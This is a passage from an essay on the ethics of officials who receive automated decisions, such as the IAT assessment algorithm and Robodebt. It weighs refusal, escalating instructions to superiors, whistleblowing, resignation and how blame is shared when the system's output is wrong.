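The argument from appeal also fails if no working review exists. Robodebt had a tribunal, but its rulings did not affect later debt notices. IAT decisions do get reviewed, though slowly, and 383 of the 989 requests for review were still open by early June 2026.

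Mortimer and Sanford Kadish, a philosopher and a lawyer, argued in *Discretion to Disobey* (1973) that an official's role can sometimes justify departing from its rules when following them would defeat the role's purpose. The official's reasons for breaking a rule must outweigh the ordinary reasons for following it by some margin. On this view, the assessor's belief that Halloran belongs two levels higher is probably not enough to justify refusal, but a clear sign that the system has assessed the wrong man would be.

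#### What refusal does for the person

Refusal helps most when the output imposes a burden. A Robodebt officer who declined to send a demand left the student no worse off. An immigration officer who declines to detain a citizen leaves her free. But if the assessor refuses to accept level 3 for Halloran, Halloran gets nothing, rather than level 5, until somebody else finishes the assessment. Most people who receive too little from the IAT would therefore be worse off if the assessor refused than if the assessor accepted the result and asked for a review the same day. The Arkansas case falls in between, because a nurse who refused to process a cut might have kept a client on her old hours for a while.

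#### Orders and outputs

Military law has a rule for people who receive orders they believe are wrong. In 1956, Israeli border police shot dead dozens of Arab villagers from Kafr Qasim who were returning home after a curfew that many did not know about. The court that convicted several of the policemen held that a soldier must disobey a *manifestly* unlawful order, which it described as one with a black flag flying over it. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, similarly limits the defence of superior orders to people who had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and only if the order was not manifestly unlawful. The rule lets armies rely on obedience in ordinary cases because soldiers do not have to assess the legality of every order.

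The rule does not transfer neatly to automated outputs. An order to shoot villagers is wrong on its face, but "level 3" looks the same whether or not Halloran should be at level 3. However, the standing instruction to accept every output can be manifestly unlawful, for example if a law requires individual consideration and a manager forbids it. An official who refuses an output is refusing that instruction, since the output is not itself an order.

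An official can ask the manager who told her to follow an algorithm to confirm that instruction, as a soldier can ask an officer to confirm an order. German federal law requires a civil servant who doubts that an instruction is lawful to tell her immediate superior and, if her doubts persist, the next one up. If the higher superior confirms the instruction, in writing if the civil servant asks, she must carry it out and is not personally responsible for it. She must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity or if she can recognise that it is a criminal or regulatory offence.

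This procedure would suit automated systems well, because a manager who has to sign an instruction such as "Pay this man at level 3 although his assessor reports that he leaves the gas on" can no longer treat the result as something the computer did. Using the procedure for every small disagreement would be unworkable, so an agency would have to reserve it for doubts about legality or serious harm.

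### Disclosure and resignation

An official who has tried internal channels may consider telling someone outside the agency. Disclosure can reach people with the power to change the whole system, which refusing in a single case cannot do. Scarr's speech to the Senate in March 2026 drew on an assessor's "fury and frustration", and freedom-of-information requests revealed the department's instructions. The case for disclosure is strongest when a fault affects many people and the agency has heard about it and ignored it.

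An official who discloses a problem outside the agency may be prosecuted. Richard Boyle, an Australian tax officer, complained internally in 2017 about aggressive debt collection and then went to the media. Prosecutors charged him over how he had gathered and shared information. He pleaded guilty to four charges in 2025, and the judge recorded no conviction, but the case had lasted more than six years. Australia's whistleblower law protects some disclosures to outsiders, but generally only after an internal disclosure and under conditions that an official would be unwise to interpret without a lawyer. Disclosure can also harm the people it is meant to help if it includes their medical records.

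Resignation is the last option in the British civil service's procedure for instructions that conflict with its code. It frees the official from taking part in what she thinks is wrong, and it can influence others if she is senior and explains why. When Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned in 2003 because she thought the invasion of Iraq was unlawful, her letter later became important evidence of what government lawyers had believed. An assessor who resigns will rarely get such attention. She will lose her income, and her replacement may be less likely to notice people like Halloran. Most front-line officials may therefore resign for the sake of their own integrity, but they have no duty to the people they assess to do so.

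### Who should answer for a wrong output

If Halloran's house burns down, an investigator will find the assessor's name on the file. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure she had little control over. This protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, after which early accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes although their instruments had misled them.

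People in this position are sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although federal investigators also criticised its safety culture. The larger problem was that she received nearly all of the punishment, rather than that she was partly blamed.

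The IAT could have a similar effect. Pugh told the Senate hearing that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it", and Rae defended it in Parliament by saying that the algorithm relies on what assessors document. Both statements are true, but when a result is wrong, they direct attention to the assessor's answers and away from the equations, which she did not write and may not override. Arkansas had the opposite problem, as nurses could blame the computer and clients could find nobody who would take responsibility for their hours.

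A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each person could know and change. The assessor is responsible for entering accurate answers, reading the evidence in front of her, and reporting a result she has good reason to doubt. If she entered "no memory problems" for Halloran without asking, much of the fault is hers. If she recorded everything correctly, objected, and told his daughter about the review, she has done most of what she could, and it would be wrong to blame her for level 3.

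Forbidding overrides can be a sound decision, but whoever makes it also accepts responsibility for errors that an override would have caught. This responsibility includes providing a way to correct those errors, giving staff time to use it, and reading what they report. In Australia, ministers made the decision and the department turned it into instructions. An assessment organisation that only passed on those instructions is less responsible, unless it discouraged its staff from raising doubts.

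Anyone who vouches for a system is responsible for the evidence behind that assurance. The department offered 22,000 assessments as a reason to trust the algorithm, although its own consultants had not judged whether the algorithm could replace a person. The director of Brandt's agency went further by calling the search infallible. If Brandt believed that and stopped reading certificates, the director shares the blame for each wrong refusal, even those Brandt could have caught. Brandt still bears some of the blame, because she had Sorley's certificate on her desk.
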